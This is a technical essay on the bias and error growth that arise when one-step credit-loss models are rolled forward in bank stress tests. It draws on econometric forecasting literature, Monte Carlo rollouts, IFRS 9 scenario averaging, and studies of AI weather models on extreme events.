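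Tests of one-step error cannot detect this bias, because it arises only when the state is uncertain.

To see how fast it grows, write the true loss rate as r + d, where r is the rollout's value and d is the deviation from it. The average of d is the Jensen gap b, so a positive b means that the rollout is too low. The variance of d is v. Near r, the slope f′ and the curvature f″ give the approximation

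f(r + d) ≈ f(r) + f′d + ½f″d²

Now average both sides. The average of d is b, and the average of d² is v + b². The rollout's next value is f(r), so whatever is left over is the next gap. Dropping b², which is usually tiny beside v, gives

next b ≈ f′b + ½f″v

The slope also stretches the spread of possible states, which multiplies their variance by f′², and each quarter adds new noise:

next v ≈ f′²v + σ²

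Both b and v start at zero. The recursion for b has the same form as the one for ordinary rollout error, but the term added at each step, ½f″v, grows as uncertainty accumulates, and more training data does not shrink it.

### A worked example

Take the same curve, with noise of standard deviation 1, and start at a loss rate of 4%. Since f(4) = 4, the rollout stays at 4% forever. The slope there is 0.76 and half the curvature is 0.02, so

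next b ≈ 0.76b + 0.02v and next v ≈ 0.5776v + 1

| Quarter | Rollout | Variance v | Jensen gap b | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.22 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 2.32 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 2.35 | 0.16 | 4.16 |

Including the small terms the approximation leaves out raises the last gap only slightly, to between 0.16 and 0.17. Over nine quarters the rollout understates cumulative losses by about 0.8 points out of 37. A one-step error of 0.05 points in the same direction every quarter would grow to 0.19 points by quarter nine at this slope, so a perfect model rolled forward this way does nearly as badly as a model with that error and no Jensen gap.

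The gap is proportional to the variance of the noise. In these recursions, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the ninth-quarter gap to 0.64, and halving it to 0.5 cuts the gap to 0.04.

The gap also depends on the slope of the curve. If a severe scenario raises the constant in the equation from 1.28 to 2, a rollout that starts at 10% stays at 10%, where the slope is 1. The variance then rises by 1 every quarter, and the gap reaches 0.72 by quarter nine. The scenario has moved the portfolio to a steeper part of the curve without changing the noise or the curvature, so a gap measured under ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to the gap under stress.

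### Which way the bias runs

The rollout understates average losses when next quarter's losses are a convex (upward-curving) function of this quarter's, and overstates them when the function is concave.

Credit models often relate the probability of default to its drivers through an S-shaped curve, which is convex below 50% and concave above. Most loans have default probabilities far below 50%, so understatement is probably the more common problem for banks. Overstatement is more likely where losses are close to a ceiling, as in a portfolio that has already lost most of what it can lose.

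A rollout of a concave revenue model overstates revenue, which makes the bank look safer, just as understated losses do.

### When the gap is zero

Wang and colleagues give two different conditions under which the gap in the inequality described earlier is zero, but neither is enough alone. In the main text, the condition is that the true average loss is an *affine* function of the state, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In the appendix, it is that the state update is affine in the new loss.

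The paper's own experiment is a counterexample to the appendix. It simulates 3,000 borrowers whose monthly losses persist at a rate of 0.85 up to 14 and 0.97 for the part above 14. The update copies the latest loss into the state, which is an affine rule, yet the gap grows from 0.0001 after one month to 0.020 after four, 0.062 after eight and 0.097 after twelve. With actual US unemployment as the macroeconomic variable, the gap reaches 0.078 after twelve months. In the linear versions, it stays below 0.0003 throughout.

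A small example shows that the main text's condition also fails. Suppose the state s records only how far the latest loss rate exceeded 4%, so that s = max(y − 4, 0), and

next y = 4 + 0.5s + noise

where the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average loss is an affine function of s. Starting from s = 0, the rollout predicts 4 in the first quarter, sets s to 0 again and predicts 4 in the second. In truth the first quarter's loss is 3 or 5, so s becomes 0 or 1, and the average loss in the second quarter is 4.25.

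If both functions are affine, each step turns the average of the old states into the average of the new ones, and no gap can arise. The update has to be affine in the old state and the new loss together. A rule such as

next balance = balance × (1 − loss rate)

is a straight line in either quantity when the other is fixed, but it multiplies two uncertain numbers. If high loss rates tend to follow high loss rates, the average of the product differs from the product of the averages. Curvature in the scenario variables does no harm, because their values are the same in every possible outcome.

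A gap of 0.097 matters more for a large portfolio than for a single loan. For each borrower, the simulation's monthly noise has a standard deviation of 2, which is much larger than the gap. Averaging over 3,000 independent borrowers cuts that standard deviation to about 0.04 but does not change the gap.

### What econometricians found

Economists encountered this problem decades before anyone applied machine learning to stress tests. Forecasters commonly solved large nonlinear economic models with every random term set to zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Predictors in a Nonlinear Simultaneous System* (Brown and Mariano, 1983) showed that such forecasts are asymptotically biased, meaning the bias remains however much data the forecaster has. *Predictors in Dynamic Nonlinear Models* (Brown and Mariano, 1989) extended the analysis to forecasts several periods ahead.

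Pemberton (1987), in *Exact Least Squares Multi-Step Prediction from Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, derived a recurrence for the best forecast, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. If F_k(y) is the best forecast k steps ahead from state y, then

F_k(y) = the average of F_(k−1)(f(y) + noise)

with the average taken over the distribution of the noise. For most curved models this is an integral that has to be worked out numerically, and Pemberton did so up to three steps ahead. The method requires the forecaster to know the noise distribution, and the computation becomes heavy at long horizons.

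In a few cases the exact answer is a simple formula. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, take a variable x that follows a linear rule, next x = φx + noise, and an outcome equal to ax + bx² one period later. The best forecast of the outcome two periods ahead is

aφx + b(φ²x² + σ²)

They call the forecast that sets future noise to zero "naïve". It leaves out bσ², which is exactly the Jensen gap.

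The naïve forecast's loss of accuracy depends on how nonlinear the process is. Clements and Smith (1997), in *The Performance of Alternative Forecasting Methods for SETAR Models*, measured this loss for threshold models, which follow one straight line when the latest value is below a threshold and another when it is above. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 series, fitted the model to 200 observations of each and forecast the next ten. They compared naïve forecasts with averages of 500 simulated paths. When the two slopes had the same sign, the naïve forecast's mean squared error five steps ahead was less than 10% higher than that of the simulated average. With slopes of 0.6 and −0.8, it was 21% to 24% higher, depending on the noise. The difference persisted at longer horizons, which Clements and Smith attribute mainly to bias.

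The advantage of simulation disappeared on real data. When Clements and Smith forecast US national output for 1991 to 1994, the naïve forecasts had mean squared errors 8% to 14% lower than the simulated ones at two to five quarters ahead. They had only twelve sequences of forecasts, so chance could explain some of this. But the naïve method also seemed best at longer horizons in their test on the 1970s and 1980s. The most likely reason is that simulation finds the average implied by the fitted model, which is an improvement only if that model is close to the truth. Clements and Smith found that their model's specification changed when they left out the data from before 1960.

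The bias may also be small. Several simulation studies had found it insignificant, and Arvin-Rad (1997) set out to explain why in *Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Predictors in Nonlinear Systems When the Disturbances Are Small*. He showed that the bias vanishes asymptotically when the noise has a small standard deviation. This is consistent with the term ½f″v, which is small whenever v is.

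Lin and Granger (1994), in *Forecasting from non-linear models in practice*, compared several remedies for forecasts two steps ahead. They suggested that fitting a new model for each horizon, which gives direct forecasts with no gap, may be satisfactory. A modeller who wants to keep a single one-step model has to simulate.

### Monte Carlo rollouts

A *Monte Carlo rollout* follows many random paths instead of one average path. Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, set out a version that takes its noise from the model's own past misses:

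1. Fit the one-step model and record its *residuals*, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. Subtract their mean so that they average zero.
2. From the observed starting state, predict the next period and add a residual drawn at random.
3. Update the state with this noisy outcome, move to the next value of the scenario path, and repeat until the horizon.
4. Repeat the whole rollout many times and average the outcomes at each horizon.

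The noise has to enter at every step, before the model makes its next prediction. Adding it only to the finished projection would widen the range of outcomes but leave their average unchanged.

Measuring a small gap takes many paths. In the worked example, individual paths have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by quarter nine. The average of 500 paths would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is nearly half the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.016 takes roughly 9,000 paths, which still requires little compute for most one-step models.

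Getting the noise right is harder. A linear rollout requires only the correct average at each step, but a curved one requires the whole conditional distribution, meaning the probability of each possible outcome from each state, including the tails. Suppose the noise in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of quarters and 10 in the other 1%. Its overall variance is then about 2, so the gap roughly doubles. But a bank with ten years of quarterly data has about a two-in-three chance of having none of the high-noise quarters in its sample. Its residuals would then miss about half the variance, and simulating more paths would not correct this.

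Choosing whether to draw from past residuals or an assumed distribution carries a similar risk. Brown and Mariano found that drawing from residuals is less efficient than drawing from the model's assumed distribution. Kock and Teräsvirta recommend drawing from the distribution if it is known and from residuals if it is not. When Clements and Smith used strongly skewed noise, residuals did better than draws from a normal distribution, but rarely by much more than 2%. Their simulations used 200 observations, though, and a bank may have far fewer quarters that resemble a crisis. Residual draws also cannot include a shock larger than the largest in the record.

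Kock and Teräsvirta suggest drawing consecutive residuals together, in their original order, in case bad quarters tend to follow one another. In *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, Politis and Wu (2023) let the size of the noise depend on the state. This seems sensible for credit losses, which may become more erratic as they rise.

Flexible learners can fit their training data so closely that the residuals are too small. Paths simulated from those residuals will then be too tightly bunched, and the estimated gap will be too small as well. Wu and Politis use *predictive residuals* to reduce this problem. They leave out one observation, refit the model, and record how far its prediction is from the omitted value.

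As a check, Wang and colleagues recommend running both an ordinary rollout and a Monte Carlo one, and preferring a direct forecast if the two differ greatly. Since both rollouts use the same learned function, comparing them can reveal curvature in the function but not a mistake in it. The check also works for forests, to which the formula for b does not apply.

Muller and colleagues simulate individual loans rather than an average borrower. Each month they move every loan at random between payment, delinquency, settlement and write-off, generating a range of whole portfolios for each scenario. Where loans have only a few possible states, a modeller can get the same average without random draws by carrying forward the probability of each state. Next quarter's probabilities are a linear function of this quarter's if the chances of moving between states depend only on the current state, the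 scenario and fixed features of the loan.

### Averaging over several scenarios

The Jensen gap in a stress test comes from uncertainty that remains *after* the scenario is fixed. When banks estimate expected losses for their accounts, they also have to average over uncertainty about the economy itself, and the two averages can be confused.

Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard that governs provisions for loan losses, the estimate must be "unbiased and probability-weighted", according to the text quoted in the IFRS Foundation's *Incorporation of forward-looking scenarios*. It must reflect a range of possible outcomes and is meant to be neither a best case nor a worst case. In 2015 an expert group on the standard's impairment rules discussed whether a bank could use a single economic scenario. KPMG (2015) illustrates the question with these figures:

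| Unemployment | Probability | Credit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 30 |
| 5% | 50% | 70 |
| 6% | 30% | 170 |

The central scenario gives a loss of 70, but the probability-weighted average of the three losses is 92. Using average unemployment, 5.1%, also understates the loss. If losses rise linearly between 5% and 6%, the loss at 5.1% is 80, which is 12 below the weighted average. This is Jensen's inequality again, with unemployment as the uncertain input.

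According to the IFRS Foundation's (2016) summary, the group considered multiple scenarios relevant when either credit losses or changes in credit risk respond nonlinearly to them. The second condition matters even if losses respond linearly, because a significant increase in a loan's credit risk changes its provision from the next twelve months' expected losses to those over its whole remaining life.

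Weighting several scenarios does not remove the gap within each one. A bank could project losses under all three unemployment rates with ordinary rollouts, weight the results correctly, and still understate all three losses. To remove both biases, it would have to simulate paths within each scenario, average their losses, and then weight the averages.

A supervisory stress test only needs to average over outcomes within its scenario. In a Monte Carlo rollout for the Fed's test, unemployment should follow the prescribed path in every run, with random draws only for what the scenario leaves open. If the runs also included milder recessions, their average would estimate the expected loss across a range of economies instead of the expected loss under the prescribed scenario, and it would usually be much smaller.

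## When the scenario leaves the training data

The bound ε·Γ_h uses one value of ε for every quarter. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) proves the same bound on the condition that the true and predicted paths both stay inside a region where the model's one-step error never exceeds ε. For a learned model, this error limit can be checked only within the training support, which a severe scenario is meant to leave.

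Suppose a bank's data cover unemployment between 3.5% and 7.5%. The bank could hold back some quarters of data and test the model on them, but that would not measure the model's error at 10% unemployment.

### How a rollout leaves the data

A scenario can leave the training data through a single extreme value, such as an unemployment rate above any in the data, or through a new combination of values, which is easier to miss. Suppose that in a bank's history, house prices fell by three percentage points whenever unemployment rose by one. A model that raises the quarterly loss rate by 0.03 points for each point of unemployment then fits exactly as well as one that raises it by 0.01 points for each point of house-price decline. In the Fed's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 points and house prices fall by 30%, so the first model adds 0.165 points to the loss rate and the second adds 0.30.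 Both models could have a one-step error of zero on all past data, and each of the two changes might have occurred before, though not together in those proportions.

The 28 variables in a scenario can combine in a great many ways, and history contains few severe recessions. Any new scenario therefore almost certainly includes some unprecedented combinations, though many of them won't affect losses.

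The projected state can also leave the training data, even when every scenario value is within the range seen in training. If a rollout has underestimated losses for several quarters, it may combine a low loss rate with very high unemployment, a pair that never occurred in the data. The model's next error may then be larger, which moves the state further from the training data.

A small change to the recursion shows what this does. Take the version of the bound that uses the true system's L and the model's errors at predicted states. Suppose the one-step error is ε₀ on the true path and grows by k for each unit of distance from it. Then

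e_(h+1) ≤ ε₀ + k·e_h + L·e_h = ε₀ + (L + k)·e_h

so drift has the same effect as a larger Lipschitz constant. With L = 0.85 and k = 0.2, the sum is 1.05, and the amplification factor after nine quarters rises from 5.1 to 11.0. The true system is still stable. The extra growth comes entirely from the model getting worse as it moves away from the data.

### What different models do outside the data

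A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, divides the possible inputs into boxes and returns the average training outcome in each box, as Nocciola and Scaglioni set out in their appendix. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so if the forest's highest threshold for unemployment is 7.3%, it makes the same prediction at 7.5%, 10% and 15%, other things equal. It also never predicts an outcome above the highest one in its training data.

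Boosted trees add up many small corrections instead of averaging the trees' predictions. The sum can go somewhat beyond the range of past outcomes, but each correction is constant past its last threshold, so the sum also levels off.

Neural networks often use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built only from these units is a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. Along any straight line away from the data, its slope eventually becomes constant. That slope depends on how the network happened to fit the few observations near the edge of the data. If a one-point increase in this quarter's loss rate raises next quarter's predicted rate by more than one point in this region, a recursive projection that reaches it can diverge.

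Linear and logistic regressions keep the shape the modeller chose, even outside the training data. In a logistic model, each extra percentage point of unemployment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, and the data can't show whether that still holds beyond the range they cover. With a coefficient of 0.3, a rise in unemployment to 2.5 points above the highest level in the data multiplies the odds by 2.1, which takes a 2% default probability to about 4.1%.

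Suppose that in the loan-loss equation β is 0.85 and each point of unemployment raises the next loss rate by 0.03 points. The loss rate starts at 0.5% a quarter, its steady level at 4.5% unemployment. Unemployment climbs in equal steps to 10% by quarter seven and stays there. If the equation holds throughout, losses total 7.3% of balances over the nine quarters.

Suppose two models match the equation perfectly up to 7.5% unemployment. Above that, one continues the straight line and the other treats any higher rate as if it were 7.5%. The table shows the error in their nine-quarter totals, in percentage points, under three assumptions about what happens above 7.5%.

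| True effect of unemployment above 7.5% | Straight-line model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as below | 0 | −0.69 |
| Twice as strong | −0.69 | −1.38 |
| None | +0.69 | 0 |

On the loans in the Fed's test, 0.69 points is about $60 billion. The bank could not distinguish these models by testing them on its own history, and neither model is the cautious choice in every case. Flattening is probably more dangerous for a bank, because it understates losses unless the true relationship also levels off.

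The flat model still understates a forest's error, because a forest also can't project a loss rate above the highest in its training data. If that maximum were 0.70% a quarter, while the true rate reaches 1.16%, the projected total would be at least 1.4 points too low. This limit matters much less in a model of individual borrowers, where each outcome is either default or no default and the data contain plenty of defaults.

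*Interpretable machine learning for default risk prediction in stress testing* applies an explainable boosting machine to a real credit-card portfolio. This type of model uses small trees to learn a separate curve for each input, then adds the curves up. It predicted defaults about as accurately as a logistic regression, with a sample one-fifth the size. But to make it more sensitive to the economy, its developers had to address its limited ability to extrapolate. Any such correction requires the modeller to choose how the curves continue past the data, and so to impose a shape, as with a regression.

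### A simulation where losses explode

In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the one-step error stayed below 0.25 when each month's loss carried over at a rate of 0.5 or 0.85, but was 80.2 at a rate of 1.05. When they used actual US unemployment as the macroeconomic variable, the error was 345,496.

| Setting with ρ = 1.05 | Months of data | One-step error ε | Bound after 12 months | Actual error |
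|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated macroeconomic variable | 72 | 80.2 | 1,276.5 | 597.5 |
| Actual unemployment, 2000–2023 | 288 | 345,496 | 5,499,310 | 2,250,900 |

These numbers mostly reflect the size of the simulated losses rather than a failure of machine learning. A quantity that grows by 5% a month grows about 33-fold in 72 months and about 1.3 million-fold in 288. An error of two million is hard to interpret when the losses themselves may be in the millions.

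The two rows are similar relative to the actual error. The one-step error is 13% of the actual error in the first and 15% in the second, and the bound is a little over twice the actual error in both. Real unemployment therefore doesn't seem to have made the model thousands of times worse. The error is larger because the series is longer and had more time to explode.

Extra-Trees, the learner used here, does fail in this scenario. It averages training outcomes, as a random forest does, so it cannot predict a value above the largest one in its training data. At 5% a month, losses grow by about 80% over the twelve test months, and most of the correct answers soon exceed that limit. A direct forecast avoids feedback but had the same limit, and it did even worse in the simulated setting, with an error of 743.6. This weakens Wang and colleagues' advice to switch to direct forecasts when ρ is above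 1, at least if the direct model also uses trees.

Held-out data from before the rollout are also the wrong place to measure ε here, because the rollout leaves the range of those data. A bank can't measure ε along the rollout instead, because the true losses there are unknown. No bank's loss rate grows by 5% a month for 24 years, so the size of these errors shouldn't carry over to real portfolios.

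### The pandemic as a test

Wang and colleagues also run a more realistic test. They train the model on data from 2000 to 2018 and then give it the actual unemployment path of 2020, which peaked at 14.7%. The one-step error along that path is about 0.8, three to four times its level under the Fed's 2024 stress scenario. The projection error rises sharply from the fourth month, peaks at about 0.75 in the sixth, and then falls part of the way back.

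The comparison makes sense given the training data, in which US unemployment peaked at 10% between 2000 and 2018. The Fed's 2024 regulatory scenario also peaked at 10%, the edge of that range, while the pandemic path went almost five percentage points beyond it. If the first month is January, the projection error peaked about two months after unemployment did. Feedback would produce such a delay, because errors made at the peak persist for a while after unemployment starts to fall.

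However, the test used real unemployment data with simulated loans. The simulated borrowers follow the same rule before and during the pandemic, so the error must come from unemployment outside the training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that government support in 2020 changed the link between unemployment and credit losses, and they say that the large ε correctly reveals this kind of break, but their test can't show that. They would treat an ε this large as a reason to withhold a calibrated projection.

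The error could easily have had the opposite sign. A forest whose predictions level off at 10% unemployment would predict too few defaults if the old relationship had continued to 14.7%. But the Fed found that the usual link between unemployment and card defaults broke down in 2020 and 2021, so a model that extrapolated the old relationship would have predicted too many. For a while, the forest might have looked more accurate than that model.

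There seems to be little published evidence on how real credit models performed in 2020. In the closest test, Nocciola and Scaglioni trained a random forest and a logistic regression on European firms up to the end of 2019, then predicted defaults in each quarter of 2020. Average precision measures how well a model singles out the few firms that default, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

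| Quarters ahead | Average precision, forest | Average precision, logistic | Brier score, forest | Brier score, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.756 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.607 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.502 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.547 | 0.443 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The forest performed better throughout, but both models deteriorated quickly. It is unclear how much of the deterioration the pandemic caused. The firms' accounts were frozen at the end of 2019, so they became more out of date each quarter, and Nocciola and Scaglioni don't report the same test for an ordinary year. Unlike a bank, they count a firm as defaulting in a quarter if its cash and operating inflows don't cover its financial expenses, whether or not it misses a loan payment. Payment holidays helped many borrowers avoid missing payments in 2020, so a bank's default records may have looked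 quite different.

### Why the forest reacted more to stress

Nocciola and Scaglioni found that their forest reacted more to a severe scenario than their logistic regression did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forests flatten outside their training data. Under the adverse scenario from the 2023 European stress test, the forest's average predicted default probability rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the first year, to roughly 7%, while the logistic regression's rose much less. The forest's increase was close to the rise in the actual default rate during the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

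The likely explanation is that most of the stressed firms stayed within the range covered by the training data. Economic variables are not among the forest's ten most important inputs, so the scenario works mainly through the firms' accounts. These are no longer held fixed in this exercise, and sales, debt, cash flow and other items move with the growth of each firm's sector. Nocciola and Scaglioni cap these movements at about 5% a quarter and 35% in total. Their data cover 10,000 firms from 2001 to 2022, including the financial crisis. A healthy firm under stress therefore comes to resemble weaker firms already in the data, many of which defaulted.

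So the forest could be sensitive without extrapolating. A forest trained only on national unemployment and national loss rates would have no such supply of weak cases. Greater sensitivity also doesn't show that the forest is more accurate, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the scenario. Nocciola and Scaglioni cite earlier work in which machine-learning methods fitted past banking crises well but struggled to outperform a logistic regression on new data.

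Nocciola and Scaglioni's forest also responds unevenly, as trees can. They raised firms' borrowing costs step by step, using higher and higher percentiles of past increases in interest rates. The average default probability jumped between the 75th and 80th percentiles, although interest rates barely changed between those points, and then rose more slowly. They interpret the jump as evidence of a strongly nonlinear effect. That might be right, but the jump could also come from many firms crossing the same few thresholds at once. Supervisors who pick scenarios on opposite sides of the jump will get noticeably different answers.

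### Removing the strong storms

Weather forecasting provides much better evidence, because forecasters find out within days whether a rollout was right. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which they removed strong storms from a model's training data and tested it on even stronger ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain it.

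The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by rollout. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full set
- a set without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
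- a set of the same reduced size that keeps all the strong cyclones and drops other moments at random
- a set without the strong cyclones of the western Pacific
- a set without those of the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different initial conditions.

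The networks trained on the full set and on the randomly reduced set forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The networks trained without strong cyclones did not forecast it well. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and the threshold for Category 5 in ERA5 is 970 hectopascals. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two groups fell below that threshold. Every forecast from the third group showed the hurricane weakening at first, and none fell below 980 hectopascals in five days.

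The failure was worse when the forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data. The networks weakened the storm, moving it back towards intensities from their training. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to diverge.

The randomly reduced set was just as small, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. The tendency of such networks to smooth out extremes can't explain it either, because all of them have it. The networks that failed also violated a basic physical balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre, but those trained on the full data did so about as badly.

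Ordinary tests did not reveal the gap, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A bank that validates a model on its average error over mostly calm years could miss a similar gap.

### What transferred between regions

Networks trained without one ocean's strong cyclones could still forecast some of those cyclones, using what they had learned from other oceans. Many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data.

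The training data without strong cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressures, but these didn't help. Low pressure is closely linked to strong wind in tropical cyclones, and the link is much looser in mid-latitude storms. The missing information was how the variables behave together, which a range check on each variable would not reveal.

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. The wind and humidity were each within their local range, but the combination of a strong south wind and very humid air had no local precedent. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

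Their explanation is *translocation*, meaning that the models had learned from similar, equally heavy storms elsewhere. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, while its forecast of the winds and pressure stayed accurate. This is good evidence that GraphCast used storms from other regions, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate, because the capped data taught it that such storms bring little rain. Removing the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but it would have required training GraphCast from scratch at great expense.

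GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall in five extreme storms that were within its global training range. Each storm brought at least 90 millimetres in twelve hours, but the five-day forecasts gave between 30 and 60, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126. A model can therefore still fail within its training range if the data there are sparse or if it smooths out sharp peaks.

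For banks, the equivalent of another ocean might be another country, another state or an earlier crisis. The Fed's card model already uses state-level unemployment, which varies more than the national rate. But a state with 10% unemployment in an otherwise healthy economy may behave differently from a country with 10% unemployment everywhere, much as a deep mid-latitude storm differs from a cyclone. A bank could repeat the experiment fairly easily by removing the 2008 crisis from its training data and checking whether the model can still project it.

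### Later results on record-breaking weather

Later studies disagree about how far the problem extends. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on heat, cold and wind beyond the local records of 1979 to 2017. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin.

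Two studies from October 2026 argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39. Anyone who examines only the record-breaking days will find this forecast three degrees too low every time, although nothing was wrong with it.

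A fairer test uses ensembles, which produce many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the main European physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. Standard statistical corrections reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but its Brier scores remained worse.

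Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, set thresholds increasingly far past the local records. As the thresholds moved further out, the lead of four AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme heat records. They also revisited single-forecast models and found that rankings could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the truth.

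These results count strongly against the claim that AI weather models generally fail on record-breaking events. They don't overturn the cyclone experiment's result, because the records were local. A temperature that is unprecedented in London is ordinary in many other places, so the models may have applied what they learned from those places. The cyclone experiment removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data, and none of these studies did anything similar.

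Current models still have trouble predicting cyclone intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated AI ensembles on 178 storms. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers could compare in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds. Its developers had trained it first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on more accurate data, but the second round didn't remove the bias.

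*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as good as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the earlier finding that having strong storms in the training data matters a great deal.

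### Accuracy inside the data is a poor guide

The cyclone experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Shikhman ran a broader study of *neural operators*, networks that learn to solve a whole family of differential equations. He trained 750 of them, 50 for each combination of three designs and five kinds of equation. He then tested them under changed conditions, including equation parameters beyond the training range, new boundary conditions, finer or coarser grids, small disturbances to the inputs, and rollouts longer than those in training.

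The Fourier neural operator was the most accurate design on all five equations under familiar conditions, but it did not stay ahead under stress. On the Poisson equation, which describes quantities such as electric potential, its error increased by the largest factor when the inputs or the grid changed. The design that was initially least accurate was the most stable on this equation.

Another reversal occurred with the Black–Scholes equation, which banks use to price options. Shikhman tested the networks on higher volatility and on types of option payoff absent from training. DeepONet had the largest error under familiar conditions but held up best under the new ones, while the convolutional network failed badly on the new payoffs.

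Leaving the training range and running a long rollout were partly separate problems. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, all three designs performed well with parameters outside the training range but deteriorated substantially in long rollouts. For the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, every design performed very poorly with new parameter values.

The reversals are probably less dramatic than they look, because Shikhman mainly reports the ratio of error under stress to error under familiar conditions. If one model's error rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and another's rises from 0.10 to 0.15, their ratios are 5 and 1.5, even though the first model's error under stress is a third of the second's. A bank comparing models for a stress test should care more about the errors under stress than about the ratios.

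## Step-by-step against direct forecasts

A direct forecast does not amplify one-step errors, because it does not feed its predictions back in as inputs. It also has no Jensen gap, because it learns the average outcome at its own horizon from the data. A severe scenario can still take it outside the conditions covered by its training data. A direct forecast is also harder to learn, because it has more inputs and far fewer independent examples.

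### Training a model for one horizon

A one-step model learns from pairs of neighbouring quarters, and a direct model for horizon h learns from longer windows. For each past quarter with at least h quarters of data after it, the modeller records the state at the start, the scenario variables over the next h quarters, and the loss rate at the end. The model then predicts the final loss rate from the rest:

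ŷ_h = F_h(s₀, x₁, x₂, …, x_h)

Wang and colleagues pool these windows over all starting dates and fit a separate F_h for each horizon h. Their bound on the error of a direct forecast contains only the largest error of F_h and sampling noise, with no amplification factor. That largest error can still rise with h, because distant outcomes are harder to learn.

The model needs the whole scenario path because losses in quarter nine also depend on unemployment in earlier quarters. Applying the loan-loss equation nine times gives

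y₉ = c(1 + β + … + β⁸) + β⁹y₀ + γ(x₉ + βx₈ + … + β⁸x₁) + noise

With β = 0.85, unemployment in the first quarter counts for 27% as much as unemployment in the ninth. A one-step regression estimates only c, β and γ, and the rollout determines each quarter's weight from them. A direct regression estimates eleven numbers: a constant, a coefficient for the starting loss rate, and one for unemployment in each of the nine quarters. If the model used all 28 variables in the Fed's scenario, the path alone would supply 252 inputs.

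A bank with 100 quarters of data has 99 pairs for the one-step regression. It has 91 nine-quarter windows, but neighbouring windows share eight of their nine quarters. Only 11 windows fit in the data without overlapping, which is one per coefficient in the simplest version. Each example is also noisier, because the outcome contains nine quarters of accumulated shocks. With β = 0.85, the noise in quarter nine has a standard deviation about 1.8 times that of a single quarter. Few of the 11 windows would contain a severe recession.

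Separate models can also produce inconsistent projections, such as a jump between quarters six and seven that comes only from switching equations. A bank that needed only the cumulative loss could train a single model on the nine-quarter total. But a capital test also measures the lowest level capital reaches during those quarters, which requires a projection for each one.

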